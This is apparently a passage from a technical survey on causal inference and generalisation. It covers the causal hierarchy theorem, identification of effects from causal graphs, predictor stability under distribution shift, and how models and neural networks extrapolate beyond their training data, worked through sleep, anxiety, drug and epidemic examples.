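The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard shows that such gaps almost always exist. For a given structural causal model, layer 2 (interventions) *collapses* to layer 1 (observations) if every model with the same joint distribution gives the same answers to all questions about interventions. Layer 3 (counterfactuals) collapses to layer 2 if every model that agrees with the given one on all interventions also agrees with it on all counterfactuals. The models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. The theorem covers causal models without loops that have finitely many measured variables, each taking finitely many values.

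Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line drawn across a square has zero area, so a dart that lands at random in the square has probability zero of hitting it, even though the line contains infinitely many points. Bareinboim and colleagues represent each model by the probabilities it gives to all counterfactual statements. These form a finite list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. A point drawn from any smooth distribution over that space has probability zero of being a model with a collapse.

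If hidden causes are possible, observational data alone never determine what an intervention would do. When the variables in a system depend on one another, we can always build a model that fits the same data in which a single hidden cause drives all of them and none affects any other. When they are all independent, we can build one in which a variable does affect another but a hidden cause masks the effect. For instance, suppose that half of all patients get a treatment, half recover, and the two are independent. The treatment may do nothing, or it may be that every untreated patient would recover if treated. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 1/2 to 3/4.

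A rival model can easily arise in the drug example. In the original model, survival depends on the drug, resistance and chance, and who gets the drug depends on hypertension and whatever else influences the doctors. Substituting the formula for who gets the drug into the equation for survival removes the drug from that equation, but the records stay identical because every patient has the same symptoms, treatment and outcome. In this new model the drug has no effect, and 44% of patients survive whether everyone gets it or nobody does.

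One might object that real causal systems aren't drawn at random, so a set of measure zero can still contain the ones we care about. The same worry applied to faithfulness. Ibeling and Icard partly answer this objection with a version of the theorem that doesn't use a measure. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some series of tests accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true, and with probability no higher than a fixed bound when it is false. Verifiable hypotheses correspond to open sets, meaning that if a distribution satisfies the hypothesis, so do all distributions sufficiently close to it.

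Ibeling and Icard prove that the cases in which the results of interventions determine all counterfactuals form a *meager* set, which is small in a technical sense and contains no non-empty open set. Such cases exist, for example in systems with no randomness. But no one could verify that a system is one of them, even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment and knowledge of the variables' time order. So any assumption strong enough to justify drawing all counterfactual conclusions from experiments is unverifiable.

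This is a weaker objection than it sounds, because statisticians assume exact independence all the time, and that isn't verifiable by this standard either, since a dependence can always be too slight to detect. An unverifiable assumption can also be refutable. Wu and Wang discuss *monotonicity*, which in the sleep example would mean that nobody becomes calmer by sleeping badly. A trial in which bad nights lowered average anxiety would refute it. If we accept monotonicity and there is no hidden common cause, the share of anxious bad sleepers who would be calm after a good night is exactly 75%.

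### How much information is missing

The theorem establishes that observation leaves something out, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing part in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that takes the joint distribution and the number of variables and outputs the answers to all questions about setting a single variable.

One of Emadi's constructions is a family of trees in which a fair coin sets the root variable and every other variable copies its parent. For every tree, an observer sees all variables equal to 0 half the time and all equal to 1 the other half. Interventions distinguish the trees, because setting a variable to 0 forces its descendants to 0 and leaves all other variables random. With n variables there are nⁿ⁻¹ possible trees, so identifying the right one takes about (n − 1) log₂ n bits. For ten variables, that is a billion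 trees and about 30 bits.

In a second construction, observation leaves far more of the model undetermined. The model has a root and two layers of m variables each. Each upper variable copies the root, and each lower variable is 1 if the root and all of its parents in the upper layer are 1, and 0 otherwise. Observation again shows only that all variables agree. But each of the m² possible arrows between the layers may be present or absent, and setting an upper variable to 0 forces exactly its children in the lower layer to 0. With m = 10, the model has 21 variables, and it takes 100 bits that observation cannot supply to specify the arrows, even though one sentence can describe everything an observer could see.

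The number of missing bits therefore grows with the square of the number of variables. Emadi proves that it cannot grow faster than that if the noise distributions and the rules by which causes combine come from a fixed finite list. If every pattern of arrows is equally likely, a sample of any size is statistically independent of the pattern. Any method of estimating how a random upper variable affects a random lower one will be wrong by at least 1/4 on average.

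These are worst cases, and very artificial ones. Real variables are rarely exact copies of each other, and, as with large equivalence classes, a question about one pair of variables needs only one of the hundred bits. Emadi also examines which assumptions shrink the gap. If the noise terms are independent, every combination of values has some chance of occurring (positivity), and we know the graph, then the gap falls to a constant that doesn't depend on the number of variables. The reason is the factorisation from the previous section. To predict the result of do(X₁ = x₁), a short program deletes the factor for X₁ and keeps the rest:

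P(x₂, …, xₙ | do(X₁ = x₁)) = P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Positivity matters because the data must determine every factor in the formula. In the layered construction, the data include no cases where an upper variable is 0 and the root is 1. A lower variable could respond to that combination in any way without changing the data, so even knowing the graph would not be enough to determine the effect.

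Under weaker assumptions, the gap is smaller than in the layered construction but still grows with the number of variables. With positivity and faithfulness but no known graph, up to about log₂(n!) bits can be missing. For ten variables that is 22 bits, enough to identify one graph in the largest equivalence class. With hidden common causes, n/2 bits can be missing even when we know every arrow and which pairs of variables share a hidden cause. Emadi's example has many separate pairs like the treatment and recovery above, and in each pair the recovery rate under treatment is either 1/2 or 3/4.

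### Effects that a known graph settles

The causal hierarchy theorem means that, without assumptions, observational data always leave some question about interventions open. But a causal graph and a joint distribution can together settle a particular question, and often do. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result.

The drug is such a case. Suppose we know that resistance affects who gets the drug only through hypertension, and that whatever else sways the doctors has no other influence on survival. Then, among patients with the same hypertension status, getting the drug is as good as random. We can compare survival within each group and average over the groups in proportion to their size:

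| | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 40% |

All the numbers in the first two rows come from ordinary records, and the last row matches the result of the intervention. Nobody had to measure resistance, although it is a hidden common cause of hypertension and survival.

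Sometimes a causal graph lets us identify an effect even when a hidden cause acts directly on both variables. In the Gaussian example, the effect of sleep loss on anxiety could be any number because job strain was hidden. Suppose the researchers also measure fatigue, that sleep loss affects anxiety only by making people tired, and that job strain affects fatigue only through sleep loss. A regression of fatigue on sleep loss gives the effect of sleep loss on fatigue, because nothing confounds the two. A regression of anxiety on both fatigue and sleep loss gives the effect of fatigue on anxiety, because job strain is unrelated to fatigue among people who have lost the same amount of sleep. If the coefficient on sleep loss in the first regression is 0.5 and the coefficient on fatigue in the second is 0.6, the effect of sleep loss on anxiety is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, although their correlation is still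 0.8.

Both calculations depend on the researchers' assumption that certain arrows are absent. In the rival drug model, where the drug does nothing, whatever influences the doctors also affects survival directly. That one extra arrow changes the survival rate under do(drug) from 25% to 44%, even though both models fit the hospital records equally well.

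## How different causal models predict differently after a shift

The night flights were an intervention, which replaces an equation with a constant. Most changes that affect a predictor are less drastic. A recession may put more people in stressful jobs, or a hospital may start sending different patients to intensive care. We can also model these changes by altering one or more mechanisms and leaving the others alone. A *mechanism* is the probability distribution of a variable given its direct causes, and the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms.

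### Which probabilities survive a shift

Predicting anxiety (Y) from poor sleep (X) requires P(Y | X). If poor sleep causes anxiety, P(Y | X) is itself a mechanism, and a change in how many people sleep badly leaves it alone. If anxiety causes poor sleep, the mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) depends on both through Bayes' rule:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) P(Y) / P(X)

A change in either mechanism will then usually change P(Y | X) as well.

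| Model | What changes | Anxiety given sleep | Sleep given anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sleep causes anxiety | how many people sleep badly | stays | changes |
| Poor sleep causes anxiety | how sleep affects anxiety | changes | changes |
| Anxiety causes poor sleep | how many people are anxious | changes | stays |
| Anxiety causes poor sleep | how anxiety affects sleep | changes | changes |
| Job strain causes both | how many people have which job | changes | changes |
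| Job strain causes both | how strain affects sleep | changes | changes |

A predictor trained on the sleep survey keeps giving the right probabilities only in the first row.

For larger graphs, *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) classifies shifts by how they change the mechanism. An arbitrary shift can change it in any way, a mean shift only adds a constant to a linear equation, and an edge-strength shift changes the effect of one cause. The paper labels an arrow unstable if that arrow may change. P(Y | Z) is the same in every environment if the mechanism for Y does not change and no unblocked path between Z and Y contains an unstable arrow.

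Their main example is a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because the hospital more often sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. But the study's purpose was to decide whom to admit, so the model would have had to predict risks for people who had not yet received any care.

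Suppose, using invented numbers, that intensive care cuts the risk of death from 30% to 10% for patients with asthma, and from 15% to 5% for the others. If 95% of patients with asthma and 10% of the others receive it, 11% of the asthma group die, compared with 14% of the others. If the hospital instead sends 10% of each group to intensive care, deaths rise to 28% in the asthma group and stay at 14% in the others. The unstable arrow runs from asthma to intensive care. The risk of death given asthma alone depends on this arrow, but the risk given both asthma and intensive care does not, because conditioning on intensive care blocks the path that runs through it.

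### When fewer people are anxious

Suppose someone uses the sleep predictor in a population where 30% of people are anxious, down from 50% in the survey. Suppose also that only the root of the causal graph, the variable with no parents, has changed.

If poor sleep causes anxiety, the share of anxious people is 0.2 + 0.6 × P(X=1), where P(X=1) is the share of bad sleepers. Anxiety can then fall to 30% only if the share of bad sleepers falls to one in six, and 80% of bad sleepers are still anxious. If anxiety causes poor sleep, a fall in anxiety to 30% changes the share of bad sleepers to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the share of them who are anxious falls to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%.

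If job strain causes both bad sleep and anxiety, the share of bad sleepers who are anxious depends on how the mix of jobs has changed. If 40% of people still have jobs with medium strain, 67% of bad sleepers are anxious. Other mixes that make 30% of people anxious give anything from 50% to 100%.

| Model | Bad sleepers | Anxious among bad sleepers | Anxious among good sleepers |
|---|---|---|---|
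| Poor sleep causes anxiety | 17% | 80% | 20% |
| Anxiety causes poor sleep | 38% | 63% | 10% |
| Job strain causes both (40% medium) | 30% | 67% | 14% |

A new survey measuring only sleep could distinguish the two causal directions. With a hundred respondents, the standard error would be at most 5 percentage points, much less than the gap between 17% and 38%.

This test relies on knowing that 30% of people are now anxious. Without that figure, finding that 38% of people sleep badly would also be consistent with poor sleep causing anxiety, in a population where 43% are anxious. Finding that 17% sleep badly would be more informative, because it would rule out the model in which anxiety causes poor sleep and only the rate of anxiety has changed. Under that model, at least 20% of people must sleep badly, because even among calm people, 20% do.

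### Predicting effects and predicting causes

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls prediction *causal* when the inputs cause the output, and *anticausal* when the output causes the inputs. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf) argues that many machine-learning tasks are anticausal, including recognising objects in pictures and inferring people's feelings from their behaviour.

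For anticausal tasks, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend learning P(X | Y) and then applying Bayes' rule with the new P(Y). Unlabelled inputs are sometimes enough to find the new P(Y). Suppose anxiety causes poor sleep, and 80% of anxious people and 20% of calm people sleep badly. If 38% of all people now sleep badly, then (0.38 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 30% are anxious. If anxious and calm people slept badly at the same rate, the share of bad sleepers would be the same however many people were anxious, so it couldn't be used to find P(Y).

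Unlabelled inputs may also help when nothing has shifted. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into its effect. Under this assumption, extra unlabelled inputs can improve an estimate of P(Y | X) only in anticausal prediction, not in causal prediction. For example, images of digits may form clusters, so a few labels per cluster are enough. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that a meta-analysis of published benchmarks fits this pattern, as do results on language tasks. The assumption is less plausible when someone chooses the cause with its effect in mind, as a doctor does when setting a dose.

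Machine learning methods often assume *covariate shift*, meaning that P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) points out that this assumption is untestable and implicitly causal. Without labels from the new population, nobody can check whether P(Y | X) has stayed the same. In the sleep example, it stays the same in only one of the three models.

### Why more of the same data does not help

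Suppose we want to know what share of bad sleepers will be anxious after the shift, and all we have is the original survey. One model predicts 80% and another predicts 63%, and both fit the survey data. McCormick proves that a larger survey cannot resolve this.

Let M₁ and M₂ be two models that produce the same training distribution but imply different answers, a₁ and a₂. An estimator is any rule that turns a dataset into an answer. For every sample size, M₁ and M₂ make each possible dataset equally likely. The estimator therefore returns a₁ with some probability p₁ and a₂ with some probability p₂, and these probabilities are the same whichever model is true. It cannot return both answers at once, so

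p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

and at least one of the two is no more than 1/2. The estimator is right with probability p₁ if M₁ is true, and with probability p₂ if M₂ is true. So no estimator can be right more than half the time under both models, whatever the sample size.

The same proof applies if estimates may be off by up to 8 percentage points, because no number is that close to both 80% and 63%.

An analyst may still have good reasons to prefer one model, but they must come from outside the data. Any given dataset has the same probability under both models, so by Bayes' rule the survey does not change the odds between them.

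McCormick uses Gregor Mendel's pea experiments as an example. In the second generation, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rules of inheritance predict this, but so does a model that ignores the parents and gives each pea a 3/4 chance of being round and, independently, a 3/4 chance of being yellow. More second-generation peas would not distinguish the two models. Crossing a round yellow hybrid with a wrinkled green plant would, because Mendel's rules then predict equal numbers of all four kinds, while the other model still predicts 9:3:3:1.

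### When the ambiguity is harmless

If nothing shifts, all the models predict equally well, as they do after some shifts. Suppose a clinic selects people only by how they sleep, and takes only bad sleepers. All three models predict that 80% of its patients are anxious. The night flights also produced a population entirely of bad sleepers, but the models' predictions differed there because the flights make people sleep badly, whereas the clinic selects people who already do.

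*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) defines when generalisation is possible. The definition uses a predictor's worst-case error, which is its highest average error under any intervention in a given set. Generalisation is possible if, for any margin, however small, there is a single predictor that meets the following condition in every model that fits the training data: its worst-case error is within that margin of the lowest achievable in that model. This holds whenever all those models agree on the joint distribution of inputs and output after each intervention.

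Causal models don't always need to agree on exact probabilities to be useful. When the share of anxious people falls to 30%, the three models in the table above give different probabilities of anxiety, but in all of them the best guess is that bad sleepers are anxious and good sleepers are not. This guess is right for 80% of people in each model. Someone who only needs a yes or no for each person can therefore use any of the three, but the choice matters to a clinic that reserves 80 places for every 100 bad sleepers and may need only 63.

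Choosing an action may likewise require only part of the causal model. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) studies an agent that learns by trial and error and knows only the Markov equivalence class of the causal graph. The paper's algorithm finds the sets of variables that could be best to intervene on in at least one graph in that class, so the agent can ignore the rest. Data from other environments can bound the results of particular actions and rule out more actions.

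### Why direct causes give the best worst case

When the models disagree, one cautious policy is to choose the predictor with the lowest worst-case error across the possible shifts. If those shifts include arbitrary interventions on the inputs, this is the predictor based on the direct causes of the output.

Christiansen and colleagues consider models of the form Y = f(X) + ξ. Here f is the *causal function*, which describes how the inputs affect Y, and ξ stands for noise and hidden causes and has mean zero. The hidden causes may affect X too. Interventions on X change neither f nor the distribution of ξ, so the mean squared error of a predictor g under intervention i is

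Eᵢ[(Y − g(X))²] = Eᵢ[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2Eᵢ[ξ(f(X) − g(X))]

If g = f, the first and last terms are zero, so the causal function f has error E[ξ²] under every intervention. Suppose one possible intervention sets X independently of the hidden causes, for example at random. Under that intervention, the last term is zero for every g and the first cannot be negative, so the error of g is at least E[ξ²]. Therefore no predictor has a lower worst-case error than f.

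This result requires that nothing change the mechanism for Y or the hidden causes. The proof uses squared error and assumes that ξ is added to f(X). At least one of the possible interventions must also break the link between the inputs and the hidden causes. For linear predictors, it is enough instead that the interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

If the shifts are limited, another predictor can do better. Take the Gaussian scores for sleep loss and anxiety, which have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Suppose that the true effect of sleep loss is 0.2 and job strain accounts for the rest of the correlation. Now let the weather add to each person's sleep loss a random amount with mean 0 and variance v, unrelated to job strain. A predictor that multiplies sleep loss by g has error

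1 − 1.6g + g² + (0.2 − g)²v

| Predictor | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 4 | v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.8 (ordinary regression) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| g = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1.26 |
| g = 0.2 (causal function) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If v is at most 1, the predictor with the best worst-case performance has g = 0.5, halfway between the regression and the causal function. But if v is 4, this predictor does worse than the causal function. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever shifts go beyond those the analyst planned for. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that predictors that withstand every shift protect against the worst case, but others can do better on average. In this example, ordinary regression does better than the causal function whenever v is below 1.

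The larger difficulty is that researchers may not know the causal function. With only these two scores and a possible hidden cause, the data are consistent with any effect. If the true effect were 0.8, g = 0.8 would have error 0.36 regardless of the weather, and g = 0.2 would be the fragile choice. Christiansen and colleagues cite this case, a linear Gaussian model with a single input, as one where generalisation is impossible.

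Knowing the causal function is not always enough to find the best predictor after a shift. In one example, interventions make X a multiple of the hidden cause. The training data do not determine the scale of the hidden cause, so models that fit equally well have different best predictors. Any linear predictor other than the causal function can then do arbitrarily badly, yet the causal function need not be the best predictor.

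### Generalising without knowing the causal function

An *instrument* can help. This is a variable that affects the output only through the inputs and is unrelated to the hidden causes. Suppose that street noise A affects anxiety only by disturbing sleep and making people drink more coffee, and that job strain H is hidden:

sleep loss = A + H + noise

coffee = A + noise

anxiety = 0.5 × sleep loss + 0.2 × coffee + H + noise

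A, H and the three noise terms are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Each extra unit of street noise raises both sleep loss and coffee by one unit, which raises anxiety by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Researchers who measure everything except H can therefore learn that the effects of sleep loss and coffee on anxiety add up to 0.7, but not how large each one is, and either could account for the full 0.7.

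They can still build an invariant predictor, one whose error doesn't change with street noise. If the weights on sleep loss and coffee add up to 0.7, street noise cancels out of the prediction error. With any other sum, the error grows without limit as the noise moves further from its usual level. *Distribution Generalization in Under-identified Causal Models* (Peters, 2022) proposes choosing the invariant predictor that is most accurate on the training data. In linear models, this predictor has the lowest worst-case error over all interventions that set street noise to a fixed level.

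| Predictor | Weight on sleep loss | Weight on coffee | Error in training | Error at A = 5 | Error at A = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.90 | 0 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Most accurate invariant predictor | 0.83 | −0.13 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Causal function | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The most accurate invariant predictor gives coffee a negative weight, even though coffee makes people more anxious. If someone loses a lot of sleep but drinks little coffee, the likely reason is job strain rather than street noise, and job strain raises anxiety. This predictor can be more accurate than the causal function because changes in street noise do not break the link between sleep loss and job strain. But it would poorly predict the effect of a government ban on coffee.

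*Exploiting Independent Instruments* (Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues, 2022) extends this approach to nonlinear functions. It requires the prediction error to be independent of the instrument, not just uncorrelated with it. The most accurate function that meets this requirement has the lowest worst-case error if at least one of the possible shifts is strong enough to remove the confounding. A version of this theorem in Peters's lecture also requires the shifts to stay within the range of the training data. *Boosted Control Functions* (2023) cautions that the relation between invariance and generalisation is more complicated for general functions than for linear ones.

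Street noise always moves sleep loss and coffee in the same direction. The immunity does not extend to a shift that raises sleep loss and lowers coffee. The effect of such a shift on anxiety depends on the difference between the causal effects of sleep loss and coffee, which the data do not determine. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) analyses such cases for linear models. If future shifts lie in directions that already varied in training, the data identify the predictor with the lowest worst-case error, even when they do not identify the causal effects. If a shift goes in a new direction, the lowest achievable worst-case error grows with the square of the shift's size, assuming some limit on how large the causal effects can be.

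For large shifts in a new direction, the best predictor does not use that direction. In the example, if street noise can also take any value, the best predictor gives sleep loss and coffee equal weights of 0.35, so it depends only on their sum. This raises its training error to 2.37. For smaller shifts, the best predictor also uses the difference between sleep loss and coffee to some extent. Kostin and colleagues also tested their method on gene-expression data. Its advantage over existing methods grew as a larger share of the test data came from experiments unlike those in training.

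## Prediction outside the range of the training data

The results on street noise and coffee relied on linear models, in which a coefficient learned from one range of inputs holds for every other range. If the causal function may be nonlinear, the training data do not constrain its values at inputs they don't include, even when we know which variable causes which.

### Adding a function that is zero on the data

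The survey in the first section covered people who sleep between 5 and 9 hours, and their average anxiety score after h hours of sleep was 10 − h. Adding any function k(h) that is zero on that range to this formula leaves the fit unchanged, so the predicted score at 3 hours, 7 + k(3), can be any number.

The version of k in the first section had a corner at 5 hours, so one might hope to exclude it by requiring smoothness. But the function that equals

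c · e^(−1/(5 − h)) for h < 5, and 0 for h ≥ 5

has no corner or jump in any of its derivatives, and at 3 hours it equals 0.61c.

Narrower classes of functions leave less freedom. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure it by taking two functions from a class that agree everywhere on the support and asking how far apart they can be at a distance of up to δ outside it. For straight lines the answer is zero. For functions whose slope never exceeds L in either direction it is 2Lδ, and for functions that only have to be monotone (always rising or always falling) it is infinite. In the sleep survey this gives:

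| Assumption | Possible average anxiety at 3 hours |
|---|---|
| The function is a straight line | 7 |
| It changes by at most 2 points per hour | 1 to 9 |
| It always falls as sleep increases | anything above 5 |
| It always falls, by at most 2 points per hour | between 5 and 9 |

A range of 5 to 9 may be good enough for a decision. But the limit of 2 points per hour has to come from outside the survey, because the slope in the survey data is 1 everywhere.

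### The early weeks of an epidemic

The function can be out of reach even when its exact form is known. In the epidemic model of D'Amour and colleagues, which the first section introduced, the input is time and the training data end after the early weeks. Of N people, S are susceptible and I are infected, and these numbers change at the rates

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

The early data determine only the growth rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.1 per day for β = 0.2 and D = 10, and also for β = 0.6 and D = 2.

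The two epidemics separate as people recover and become immune. If a share s of the population is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate βs − 1/D. Once a tenth of the population has caught the disease, this is 0.08 per day in the slow-recovery epidemic and 0.04 in the other. Infections peak when the rate reaches zero, at s = 1/(βD). Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population infected at that moment:

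1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD

| β | D (days) | Early growth per day | R | Infected at the peak | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 15% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |

Models that fit the same early case counts can predict epidemics that differ tenfold in the number of hospital beds needed. A hospital therefore cannot tell from those counts alone how many beds to prepare.

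The spread of forecasts from repeated fits does not measure this uncertainty, because it depends partly on the distribution from which the analyst draws the starting values of D. Epidemiologists who advise governments instead use outside data on the course of infection in patients to constrain D, and on how often people meet to constrain β. If patient studies put D at 5 days, only the middle row is left.

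### A sine wave and a polynomial

Two functions can cause the same trouble without agreeing exactly. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compared sin(x) with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and almost 800 at 3π.

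How well could anyone tell them apart using only data between −π and π? Suppose there are n observations with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and let ε be the root-mean-square gap between the two functions in that window. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can be right with a probability above

Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

under both functions, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The reason is geometric. Under either function, the n responses form a Gaussian cloud around that function's values, and the centres of the two clouds are about √n · ε apart. The best test picks the nearer centre, and it goes wrong when noise carries the data past the midpoint.

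For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With σ = 0.1 and 1,000 observations, the bound is 59%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. The bound also applies to cross-validation and error on held-out data, because both use the same observations. But unlike McCormick's bound for models with identical distributions, this one rises with the sample size, reaching 95% at about 50,000 observations.

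Aguilar and colleagues ran their main experiment without noise, and in that case the bound excludes nothing. They acknowledge that noiseless data identify the function, so the errors they found do not prove that the task was impossible. The errors come from how each method chooses among functions that fit almost equally well.

They trained models on values of sin(x) between −π and π and tested them between π and 3π. Some models received x itself, and others received the Fourier features sin x and cos x. Besides a neural network trained from scratch, they used two foundation models, TabPFN for tables and TimesFM for time series, and left the pretrained weights frozen. Errors are percentages of the average size of the target:

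| Model | Input | Error in the training window | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 156% |
| Neural network | Fourier | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226% |
| TabPFN | Fourier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | x | not reported | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | Fourier added | not reported | 1.0% |

The Fourier features map x and x + 2π to the same point, so every test input matches one from the training window and the model does not have to extrapolate. One of the features is sin x, the function the model is meant to learn. If the true function were the polynomial instead, the same predictions would be wrong by almost 100%.

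TimesFM did well on x alone because it tends to produce periodic forecasts. Given data from the polynomial, it still produced a forecast close to the sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Its success on the sine therefore comes more from pretraining than from the data in the window.

Accurate extrapolation requires a suitable method as well as good features. In another experiment, the candidate functions were x² and 4^(x−1), which agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and nearly agree in between. Models trained on that range had to predict values up to x = 10. Taking logarithms of x and y turns x² into a straight line, and linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2%. With the same logarithms, a neural network had an error of 83% and TabPFN 85%. Logarithms compress the test inputs but leave them outside the training range, so the method must also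 extend the straight line beyond that range, as linear regression does by construction.

The same result held for real planets. Kepler's third law makes the logarithm of a planet's orbital period a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from the star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets whose distance from their star was less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets further out. The error was 3.8% for linear regression on the logarithms, 61% for a network on the logarithms, and 79% for a network on the raw numbers.

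Partly correct features can give larger errors than raw inputs. In a periodic problem with four interacting inputs, using Fourier features for only some of the inputs gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the raw inputs. Features with a frequency 10% too low fitted the training window slightly better than features with the correct frequency, but their error outside the window was about thirty times higher.

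Aguilar and colleagues say that extrapolation requires the right commitment, which can come from the features, the type of model or the pretraining. This claim is so broad that it nearly restates the problem, which is that something other than the data must determine a model's predictions outside the data's range.

A small amount of data from just outside the training range can be more useful for choosing a model than a large amount from inside it. In 300 trials, cross-validation chose Fourier features over polynomials and raw inputs 81% of the time. Choosing by the error on a narrow strip just outside the range selected Fourier features every time, because the candidates' predictions had already begun to diverge there. Error on the strip can't distinguish between functions that diverge only further out.

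### How neural networks continue

Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed *activation function* to the result. The shape of this function largely determines the network's predictions far from the training data.

The most common activation function, ReLU, is max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and rises in a straight line for positive z. A network with one input combines such pieces, so its output is a straight line beyond the last point where the slope changes. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent quickly become linear along every direction from the origin as inputs move outside the training range. These networks can therefore extrapolate linear functions well, but they can match other functions outside that range only if those functions are nearly linear along the same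 directions.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted x² between −3 and 3 with three small networks that differed only in their activation function. All three fitted the training range almost exactly.

| Activation | Shape of a single unit | Network outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | flat on one side, straight on the other | continues roughly along 6x − 9 on the right, so about 27 at x = 6, where x² is 36 |
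| Sigmoid | flat on both sides | levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other |
| GELU | a smoothed ReLU | grows in a straight line on both sides, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200, where x² is 40,000 |

GELU is common in the transformers behind language models. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the network did not, because 34 of its 64 units had positive input weights and grow to the right, while the other 30 had negative ones and grow to the left. In a wider test, 14 of 15 GELU networks diverged on both sides, and the exception had only positive weights.

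When the true function has the same form as the network, extrapolation can succeed at any distance from the training data. The function |x| consists of two straight lines, and a ReLU network trained on an interval around the corner extends both lines with practically no error. A sawtooth with fifty teeth is also made of straight lines, but training data that cover only three teeth do not determine where the others are. Rocha and colleagues therefore require that the network can represent the function and that the training data include every bend.

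The claim about divergence covers only networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers. In earlier experiments on image and language tasks, the predictions of networks with many inputs tended to drift towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was the single prediction that best fit the training data. It is no closer to the true function than a diverging prediction, but it looks less suspicious.

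A neural network's activation function determines the general shape of its predictions outside the training range, but not their slope or level. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, trained ten networks from different random starting points on the same noiseless data. Their predictions agreed inside the training range but differed outside it, and widening the range did not prevent this.

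### Analytic functions

Some assumptions identify the function outside the support. A function is *analytic* if, around every point, it equals its Taylor series. Polynomials, exponentials and the sine are analytic. If two analytic functions on the real line agree on an interval, however short, they agree everywhere. So if the anxiety curve is analytic, its exact values between 5 and 9 hours determine its value at 3 hours. The smooth function k above is not analytic at 5 hours, so it isn't a counterexample.

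The weakness of this assumption is that it needs the values exactly. The function

0.001 · e^(5(5 − h))

is analytic and never exceeds 0.001 between 5 and 9 hours, yet at 3 hours it equals 22. Adding it to the anxiety curve would change nothing that a survey could detect. With a larger number in the exponent, the change at 3 hours can be as large as we like. The sine and its Taylor polynomial are both analytic too. To get a usable estimate from a finite sample, we also need some limit on how fast the function can change.

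### Noise that reaches past the edge of the data

Regression usually assumes that Y = g(X) + noise. Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, assumes that Y = g(X + noise), where g is monotone. Noise can then move an input near the edge of the data past that edge before g is applied, so the observed responses there give information about g outside the training range.

Suppose that people in the survey misjudge their sleep, so that actual sleep equals reported sleep plus an error of up to an hour in either direction. The error has the same symmetric distribution whatever people report. Anxiety depends only on actual sleep, through a function g that always falls as sleep increases. Among people who report 6.5 hours, the median anxiety is g(6.5). Among people who report 7 hours, the share with anxiety above g(6.5) is the chance that the error is below −0.5 hours. Repeating this for other reported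 amounts of sleep gives the whole distribution of errors.

If 5% of errors are below −0.9, then among people who report 5 hours, the most anxious 5% are those who actually slept less than 4.1 hours, and the lowest score among them is g(4.1). In this way the survey identifies g down to 4 hours, although nobody reported less than 5.

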